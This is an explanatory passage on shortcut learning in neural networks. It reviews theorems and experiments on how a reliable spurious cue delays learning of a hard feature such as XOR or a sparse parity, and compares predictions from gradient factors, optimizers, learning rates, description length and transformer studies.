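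The proof bounds the XOR weight's total growth by comparing this limit with the growth of the cue weight. Any step that could enlarge the XOR weight by a given percentage also adds a proportional amount to w_cue². Since w_cue² ends at about log log n, these percentages add up to at most a constant multiple of log log n. The XOR weight therefore grows by a factor of at most a power of log n during the whole phase.

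### The theorem and its budget

Phase II ends when γ̄ reaches about log log n. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem shows that at that point, with probability at least 1 − n^(−C), the network's accuracy is at least 1 − n^(−C) on majority examples and at most n^(−C) on minority examples. For large n, the network gets nearly all minority examples wrong because it follows the cue, whereas guessing would get half of them right.

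The table lists the main conditions and gives the value of each limit at n = 100. It also shows the settings of a simulation in which LaBonte and Muthukumar observed the same phases.

| Quantity | Condition | Limit at n = 100 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share m | far below 1/log n | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate η | far below 1/(log n)³ | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Width | far above (log n)⁵ | 2,071 | 10 |
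| Batch size, for θ = 0.01 | far above n(log n)⁶/θ² | 9.5 billion | 5,000 |

"Far below" and "far above" describe what happens as n grows, so the limits are not sharp thresholds at n = 100. Even so, the simulated network was far outside the conditions on width and batch size and still behaved as the theory describes, which suggests that the effect depends less on those conditions than the proof does. The batch size may still matter. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports that small batches and large learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, and proves this for linear models.

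The most restrictive condition is that the minority share m must shrink faster than 1/log n. The cue's growth factor, 1 − m − ψ(γ̄), is roughly e^(−γ̄) − m, and e^(−γ̄) is about 1/log n at the end of Phase II. If m were larger than 1/log n, the factor would turn negative before the phase ended and the cue weight would decline, but the proof relies on it never declining. A fixed share of 10 percent, as in the report's running example, violates the condition once n is large enough.

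The network fails even though it has enough minority examples. If m is 1/(log n)², for instance, a batch of the required size contains more than n of them, far more than it takes to identify two bits.

LaBonte and Muthukumar describe the result as a failure at the budget that is enough to learn XOR alone. This is true only approximately, and the details depend on the starting weights:

- If θ is 1 over a power of log n, a batch of n times a power of log n is enough. The run lasts for a time of about log n / log log n, slightly less than the log n that XOR alone requires.
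- If θ is 1 over a power of n, the run lasts for a time of about log n. But the batches must then be larger by a power of n, and LaBonte and Muthukumar believe that such small starting weights slow the learning of XOR even further.

The final accuracy alone doesn't prove in either case that the cue caused the failure, because a network started from the same weights without a cue might not have finished either. The bound on the XOR weight is stronger evidence. The weight grows by at most a power of log n with the cue, whereas Glasgow's rate of 0.4 without it would multiply the weight by e^(0.4 × time), which exceeds every power of log n over the same run.

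The theorem also leaves open whether the network would learn XOR after the run ends, because it proves only that the network relies on the cue at a particular time. To prove that the network never learns XOR, one would have to show that the XOR weight stays small for any length of training. The argument cannot show this because it stops when γ̄ reaches log log n.

### An idealized neuron with a constant minority share

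For a constant m, LaBonte and Muthukumar did not prove a theorem about the whole network. Instead, they simplified the Phase II equations to describe one representative neuron with a cue weight and an XOR weight. They set its second-layer weight |a| equal to w_cue. The margin is then

- |a|(w_XOR + w_cue) on majority examples
- |a|(w_XOR − w_cue) on minority examples

so the neuron starts to classify minority examples correctly when the XOR weight overtakes the cue weight. The weights change at the rates

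dw_cue/dt = |a| × [(1 − m)r₁ − m r₂]

dw_XOR/dt = a² × [(1 − m)r₁ + m r₂] × w_XOR

where r₁ and r₂ are the sizes of the residual on majority and minority examples, that is, ψ of minus the margin. Minority examples push the cue weight down, but both groups push the XOR weight up.

While the XOR weight is negligible, the cue's output, |a| × w_cue, settles at its best value, γ = log((1 − m)/m). The residuals are then m on majority examples and 1 − m on minority examples, so the bracket in the second equation becomes 2m(1 − m).

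Since |a| and w_cue are equal, each of them is √γ, and the factor a² in the equation is γ. The XOR weight therefore grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2m(1 − m)γ

The XOR weight overtakes the cue weight when it reaches √γ, after a time of

log(√γ / initial XOR weight) / R

The table uses an initial XOR weight of 0.001, which is the typical size, θ/√n, in the simulations with n = 100 and θ = 0.01.

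| Minority share m | γ | Cue weight √γ | Growth rate R | Crossing time | Steps at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 18 | 370 |
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 84 | 1,690 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 2.63 | 0.0138 | 571 | 11,400 |

Each tenfold reduction in the minority share multiplies the crossing time by four to seven. The initial XOR weight matters less because it appears inside a logarithm. Making the weight ten times smaller adds about six units of time at m = 0.1 and 167 at m = 0.001.

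Time in the formula starts when the cue has saturated. Before that, at m = 0.1, the cue weight takes roughly 12 additional units of time to grow from about 0.01 to its final size, while the XOR weight changes by only a constant factor. LaBonte and Muthukumar argue that ignoring the growing XOR weight's effect on the residual shifts the crossing by an amount that depends on m but not on the initial XOR weight.

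The same formula applies, more loosely, to the theorem's setting. If m is 1/(log n)², the crossing time is about (log n)³ / log log n, while the theorem describes the network after a time of at most about log n. In the simplified model, then, XOR eventually overtakes the cue, but long after the training time the theorem covers.

### How far to trust the crossing time

The equation for the XOR weight is the weakest part of the model because it comes from an upper bound, which does not show that the weight grows at all. LaBonte and Muthukumar took the Phase II upper bound on XOR growth, treated it as an equality, and replaced its factor e^(−cγ̄) with the bracket above.

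Glasgow's flipping argument gives a reason to doubt the positive average push in the equation. If the cue alone determines whether a neuron is on, the pushes on a small XOR weight cancel and their average is zero. XOR would then have to grow in neurons where the cue weight is small or the other weights can still cancel it.

The formula also gives implausible answers for weak cues. At m = 0.49, where the cue is almost useless, the crossing time is 265, three times as long as at m = 0.01. The model assumes that the second-layer weight equals the cue weight, so a weak cue keeps the second-layer weight small and slows the learning of XOR. In a real network, the second-layer weight can grow together with the XOR weight, as it does in Glasgow's proof. The formula is useful only when the cue is fairly reliable, and even then only as a rough estimate.

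### Simulations with a constant minority share

The evidence that whole networks eventually learn XOR in this setting comes from simulations. The main ones used 100 input bits, 10 neurons and batches of 5,000, and LaBonte and Muthukumar repeated them with 1,000 bits and 100 neurons. The results are individual runs without statistical tests, so they illustrate the behaviour but do not measure how much it varies.

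When the minority share was large enough, several neurons in the 100-bit network began to learn XOR around step 500. In one of these runs, the cue weights grew exponentially and then shrank. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the cue overshoots its balance point and that its decline lets the XOR weight grow. This explanation does not fit the idealized neuron, whose cue weight approaches √γ without overshooting and declines only after the XOR weight has grown enough to affect the residual.

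Unlike the idealized neuron, the simulated networks used separate neurons for XOR and for the cue, as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. This separation is consistent with the objection based on flipping the XOR bits. It also helps explain why retraining only the last layer can reduce reliance on a cue, since retraining can give more weight to the existing XOR neurons.

The minority margin stayed strongly negative when the minority share was small. With larger shares it eventually became positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons still responded to the cue, even at the largest minority shares.

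LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest studying the limit of infinitely many neurons to turn these observations into a theorem. Such a proof would have to track the whole distribution of cue and XOR weights. It could not rely on majority and minority examples having equal and opposite margins, because that pattern disappeared in the simulations at larger minority shares.

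## Predicted and measured delays

If a fitted cue shrinks the gradient by the factor 4ρ(1 − ρ), training should take up to 1/(4ρ(1 − ρ)) times as long as it would without a cue. This predicted maximum is 1.6 times as long at ρ = 0.8, 2.8 times at 0.9 and 25 times at 0.99. The most direct measurements available are from Qiu and colleagues, who recorded how long networks take to learn the hard feature.

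The experiments used two-layer networks of width 100, trained from ordinary random weights with stochastic gradient descent and the logistic loss. Each batch had 64 new examples, and an epoch was 10,000 examples, or about 157 steps. The cue and the hard feature were either both parities or both thresholded staircases, and there were 30 networks for each setting.

Training time was counted in epochs until the network's predictions reached a correlation of 0.95 with the hard feature on uniformly random inputs, which means 97.5 percent accuracy. On such inputs the cue disagrees with the hard feature half the time, so a network that follows only the cue has a correlation of 0.

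### Reliability of the cue

Training time hardly changed until ρ reached about 0.8, and then it rose steeply. Parities became much slower to learn above 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues show the times as bar charts without listing the values, so the formula can be compared with them mainly by shape. The shapes agree well. The predicted multiple is 1.04 at ρ = 0.6 and 1.2 at 0.7. It grows by 56 percent between 0.5 and 0.8, then sixteenfold between 0.8 and 0.99. On a chart tall enough to show the last bar, the first few would look almost level, so a smooth curve could produce the apparent threshold.

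This only weakly supports the exact formula, because other steep curves would look similar. If the errors in the gradient had a fixed size, the multiple at 0.99 would be about 640 instead of 25. LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealized neuron gives about a fivefold rise between 0.9 and 0.99, while the formula gives a ninefold rise.

One of the two explanations Qiu and colleagues offer for the threshold is that the cue's gradient exceeds the hard feature's only when the cue is reliable enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* derives a condition of the same form for very wide networks: the cue leads if its strength times 2ρ − 1 exceeds the hard feature's strength. A threshold at ρ = 0.8 would require the hard feature to be 60 percent as strong as the cue.

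For parities this is usually far from true. The majority-vote formula gives the value of ρ above which the cue has a stronger signal than the hard feature in the first gradient. For 21 bits and the degrees that Qiu and colleagues use in several of their parity experiments (10 for the hard feature and 4 for the cue), that value is 0.52. The formula assumes starting weights of equal size, which their networks did not have, but a simple cue should still have the stronger signal well below ρ = 0.8.

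Their other explanation is that a network has more trouble unlearning a very reliable cue, which it retains even with regularization. This matters for the measured times because the network classifies minority examples correctly only when its output for the hard feature exceeds its output for the cue. If the cue's output stays at its best value throughout, their formula for the loss implies that the hard feature's output must reach

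½ log((3ρ − 1)/(1 − ρ))

This is 0 at ρ = 0.5, 1.0 at 0.8, 1.4 at 0.9 and 2.6 at 0.99. The requirement grows too slowly to explain a steep rise by itself. It should also matter less for parities than for staircases, because the network's output grows very quickly once it has found a parity's hidden bits, while it learns staircases more gradually.

Retraining only the last layer can separate unlearning from learning. Qiu and colleagues did this on data where the cue was uninformative. In the parity task, retraining reduced the average last-layer weight from 1.53 to 0.57 for hard-feature neurons and from 0.97 to 0.01 for cue neurons. Retraining improved accuracy most early in training. By then the hidden layer already contained more of the hard feature than the output used, so part of the measured delay comes from the last layer rather than from the search for hidden bits.

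### Complexity of the cue

The factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) depends only on the cue's reliability, but the measured delays depend on the cue's complexity. Simpler cues generally caused longer delays, and a cue almost as complex as the hard feature still slowed training.

Timing can explain much of this. Until the network has fitted the cue, the hard feature's gradient is at full strength. Suppose that fitting the cue takes a fraction r of the time needed to learn the hard feature alone, and that progress then continues at 4ρ(1 − ρ) times the original rate. The total time is multiplied by

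r + (1 − r)/(4ρ(1 − ρ))

The table applies this to a hard feature of degree 10 in 21 bits with ρ = 0.9, using the majority-vote gaps and r calculated from the 1/g² rule.

| Degree of the cue | Cue's gap ÷ hard feature's gap | Cue leads when ρ exceeds | Estimated multiple of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 278 | 0.501 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.52 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.82 | 1.7 |

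This estimate is rough because the gaps change during training, but it predicts a noticeable delay from a cue of degree 8, as in the experiments. It also suggests that the network then learns the two features at nearly the same speed, so small differences between starting weights could decide which it learns first. Qiu and colleagues did find that parity runs varied most when the cue was both reliable and complex. Staircase runs had clearer delays and were more consistent.

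Qiu and colleagues describe the relation between the cue's complexity and training time as a "concave U-shaped phenomenon", meaning that training time first rises and then falls as the cue becomes more complex. Part of the rise comes from their choice of baseline, since the bar at degree 0 represents training without a cue. If a moderately complex cue really causes a longer delay than a very simple one, the formula above can't explain the difference. The reason may be that a more complex cue occupies more of the network's 100 neurons, but they did not test this.

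When the dataset is fixed, a network that is slow to learn the hard feature may never learn it. In the experiments on cue complexity, the parity inputs had 20 bits, and some runs used a fixed set of 20,000 training examples, about 2 percent of all possible strings. Many of these runs ended with a low correlation with the hard feature, and the starting weights strongly affected the result. The longer the hard feature takes to emerge, the more time a network has to memorize the minority examples.

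### Images and pretrained networks

Qiu and colleagues also trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Domino, the dataset of joined vehicle and digit pictures, with the digit as the cue and ρ = 0.95. They had only 10,000 vehicle photographs, and the network's correlation with the hard feature stayed well below 0.9, so it never reached the 0.95 correlation that defined the finishing time for bit strings. The image experiments therefore show how much of the hard feature a network learns, but not whether training takes the predicted 5.3 times as long.

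The image results agree with the bit-string results on complexity. Replacing the digits 0 and 1 as the cue with the harder pair 7 and 9, or with pictures of dresses and coats, reduced the harm to the final result. But a hard cue could still cause harm. When the task was to tell cats from dogs and the cue was cars versus trucks, the correlation with the hard feature was 0.375, compared with 0.70 without a cue. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 0.55, so about half of the loss came from how the network used its features.

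The theory assumes that separate neurons handle the cue and the hard feature, and this was also roughly true for images. Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with the background as the cue. In a network trained on it, Qiu and colleagues identified 135 last-layer neurons useful for recognizing the bird and 72 useful for recognizing the background, with only six in both groups.

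The order of learning also matches the prediction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* tracked a ResNet-50's outputs on Waterbirds for the bird alone and for the background alone, and the output for the background converged much faster. Qiu and colleagues found the same early rise of the cue with coloured digits, where colour is the cue and shape is the hard feature.

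Pretraining changed these results more than anything else. The pretrained networks had already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet. On Domino, Qiu and colleagues' pretrained networks were nearly insensitive to the cue's complexity and reliability, and they relied little on the cue throughout training. On Waterbirds, networks with random starting weights did not learn to recognize the birds at all.

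This is consistent with the lower bounds, which apply to a learner with no prior information about the target. Pretrained weights provide such information by favouring certain functions. When a hidden neuron already computes the hard feature, the last layer's gradient entry for it is close to 1 instead of 0.001. At ρ = 0.95 this entry is multiplied by 0.19, which still leaves it large enough to detect with a few dozen examples.

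The network did the work of finding the feature during pretraining. ImageNet has labels for many birds and vehicles, which directly helped the network learn to recognize them, much as slope labels helped the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Pretraining on unrelated data would not necessarily help a network learn an arbitrary hidden parity. For a practical task, a bound that assumes random weights applies only to features the network has not already learned in pretraining.

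### Optimizers that rescale gradients

Adam and similar optimizers can compensate for a small gradient, but they cannot improve its signal-to-noise ratio, because multiplying a gradient entry by a constant scales the signal and the noise equally. In the running example, with the majority-vote neuron and a batch of 64, the noise in the gradient entry for a hidden bit is about 80 times the signal at the start and about 130 times once the network has fitted the cue.

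Vasudeva and colleagues compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent on the bit strings of Qiu and colleagues. The cue was a single bit with ρ = 0.9, and the hard feature was a thresholded staircase of degree 8 in 50 bits. They retrained the last layer to measure how much of each feature the hidden layers contained.

| Optimizer | Test accuracy | Correlation with hard feature after retraining | Correlation with cue after retraining |
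|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 89.6% | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Adam | 97.9% | 0.87 | 0.36 |

The network trained with stochastic gradient descent was about as accurate as predicting from the cue alone. The comparison was made at the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, so faster training alone doesn't explain Adam's advantage. If Adam only enlarged every step by the same factor, the two networks would follow roughly the same path and contain similar features at the same loss. But Adam rescales each gradient entry separately, which can raise the small entries for the hard feature relative to the large ones for the cue.

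However, these data are a favourable case for Adam, because a staircase has single-bit terms that give a strong signal. The proofs by Vasudeva and colleagues also use exact average gradients, which have no sampling noise. Neither result shows how much Adam helps with a hidden parity whose gradient is mostly noise.

Adam also doesn't remove the effect of a cue in image experiments. Qiu and colleagues used it in their Domino experiments and still saw the cue interfere. On Domino at ρ = 0.95, Vasudeva and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst-classified group of 0.8 percent with stochastic gradient descent and 14.2 percent with Adam. Retraining the last layer raised these to 71.0 and 84.7 percent. Most of the failure therefore came from the last layer under both optimizers, but Adam's hidden layers contained more of the hard feature.

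Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each update to a layer as a matrix and makes all the matrix's independent directions equally strong. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. In these networks, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, while simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed.

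They also trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, each with one extra pixel whose position always revealed the digit, so there were no minority examples. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent learned the digit's shape better than Muon did, because the shape was the stronger feature and Muon learned the pixel alongside it. When the pixel was bright, Muon learned the shape better. Learning both features at the same speed thus helps the hard one only if the cue would otherwise be learned faster.

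Dragutinović and colleagues compared the optimizers at the point in training when each was most accurate on pictures without the pixel. A developer who didn't know about the cue could not choose the stopping time this way. The experiment also doesn't test a hidden parity. Muon makes every direction in the gradient equally strong, which would amplify directions that are only noise when noise dominates the gradient. Its speed on clear but weak features may therefore not carry over.

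### Large learning rates

A larger learning rate shortens training when noise isn't the limit. Barsbey and colleagues report that networks trained with larger learning rates also did better on test data in which the cue was uninformative. They trained fully connected networks on the parity data with 10 percent minority examples, using a constant learning rate until the training accuracy reached 100 percent.

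The same pattern held for several image datasets and networks. On coloured digits with 2.5 percent minority examples, the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. A pretrained image transformer also benefited on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, so pretraining had not removed all its reliance on cues.

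Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to confident mistakes on minority examples, which come to dominate the loss because a large learning rate quickly makes the network's outputs larger. As evidence, they found that test accuracy was higher in runs where minority examples reached a larger peak share of a batch's loss. But both quantities depend on the learning rate, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other.

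The average gradient implies the opposite, but the design of the experiments may explain the discrepancy. In the experiments, the network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset until it fitted the data completely, which a network can do by following the cue and memorizing the exceptions. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that small learning rates allow this, while the large updates caused by confident mistakes disrupt the neurons for the cue. A network in online training has no fixed exceptions to memorize. The experimental results therefore concern which solution a network reaches, and give little information about how long it takes to find the hidden bits.

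### Description length

A different theory ignores gradients and treats learning as data compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a network chooses the rule that allows the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples, its length is

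L + N × (average cost per label)

where L is the length of the rule in bits. The cue is cheap to describe but leaves a cost on every label. The hard feature has a larger L and a lower cost per label. With little data the cue gives the shorter description, and above some dataset size the hard feature does.

The answer depends heavily on how one measures L. In the running example, naming a pair among 1,275 takes 10.3 bits, and naming a set of four among 249,900 takes 17.9 bits. A cue that is right 90 percent of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. The hard feature would therefore give the shorter description after about 16 examples, which is far too few for a network trained by gradient descent to learn it.

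Marty and colleagues instead measure L by how hard a rule is for the network to learn. They train the network on larger and larger datasets in which only one feature is informative, and add up the excess loss of its predictions until it has learned the rule. This gives a very different L for a hidden parity. If the network needs M examples to find the parity, it can only guess until then, so its excess loss is about one bit per example and L is about M bits.

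If the cue's own length is negligible, the switch then comes at N = M/H(ρ), where

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

is the cost per label of using the cue. The cue therefore multiplies the number of examples by 1/H(ρ). Although this calculation uses no gradients, the result resembles the prediction from the gradient factor.

| ρ | Multiple from the gradient factor | Multiple from description length |
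|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 12 |

Both curves are flat at first and steep near ρ = 1, so the threshold Qiu and colleagues observed is consistent with either. The predictions differ by a factor of two at ρ = 0.99, so exact timings there could distinguish them.

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on coloured digits. The task was to decide whether a digit was below or above 5, with colour as an unreliable cue. They predicted the dataset size at which a network should switch from colour to shape, then trained networks on datasets of many sizes and recorded when the switch occurred. As predicted, networks switched at smaller dataset sizes when colour was less reliable. In other runs, a watermark specific to each data source predicted the label better than shape did, but the network had to memorize many patterns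 to use it. With enough data, the networks switched from shape to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

This is stronger quantitative evidence than the gradient factor has, but its scope is narrower. The theory takes each feature's difficulty from separate training runs, so it predicts how features compete but doesn't explain why a parity is hard to learn, which the statistical-query bounds address. The networks also switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change because it lets a network use only one feature at a time.

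Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of the hard feature, which lowers L and allows an earlier switch. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the Domino results.

### Transformers

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found that more data does not always lead transformers, the type of network used in language models, to favour the more predictive feature, so the amount of data is not the only factor. Each dataset combined several parities on separate blocks of bits, each using half the bits in its block. Paren compared a small transformer with an ordinary fully connected network, training both with Adam or a close variant.

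The experiments with two features used two parities. One had a block of 8 bits and predicted 85 percent of the labels. The other had a block of 6 to 12 bits, and its reliability varied between datasets. With at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every case. The transformer took more training steps on larger datasets.

A harder dataset combined five weak parities, each right 60 percent of the time, with one parity that was always right. After 100,000 steps on 8,000 examples, both networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but generally failed to learn the reliable parity when its block had 10 or more bits. When the weak parities had two-bit blocks, the networks began to fail when the reliable parity's block reached 14 bits. The simplest cues did the least harm, which reverses the usual pattern for a single cue. But larger weak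 blocks also lengthened the whole input, with the five cues taking up to 30 bits, and a longer input makes any hidden parity harder to find.

Fresh examples in every batch improved the fully connected network but often made the transformer worse. This goes against the description-length account, which assumes that the learner finds the shortest description. The transformer had not fitted its training distribution, so it was far from finding that description.

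The cues may not be the main cause of the transformer's failure. When Paren trained it for 10,000 steps on fresh examples of a single parity, with no competing feature, it failed on blocks of more than 10 bits. Measuring how much the cues delay learning would require runs with the same input length and number of steps but uninformative cues. The two architectures also differed in size, learning rate and regularization, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

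*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) found a related weakness when the inputs contained errors. Transformers learned sparse parities better than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences, but failed on noisy Boolean functions more generally. Experiments with modified loss functions linked this failure to the transformers' bias toward simple functions. Noisy inputs differ from cues, but both can lead a network to learn a simpler function instead of the correct one.

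Paren suggests that more varied data lowers the signal-to-noise ratio of a transformer's updates and so slows its search for the relevant bits. This explanation would connect these failures to the theory of the Fourier gap, but Paren did not measure the gradients.
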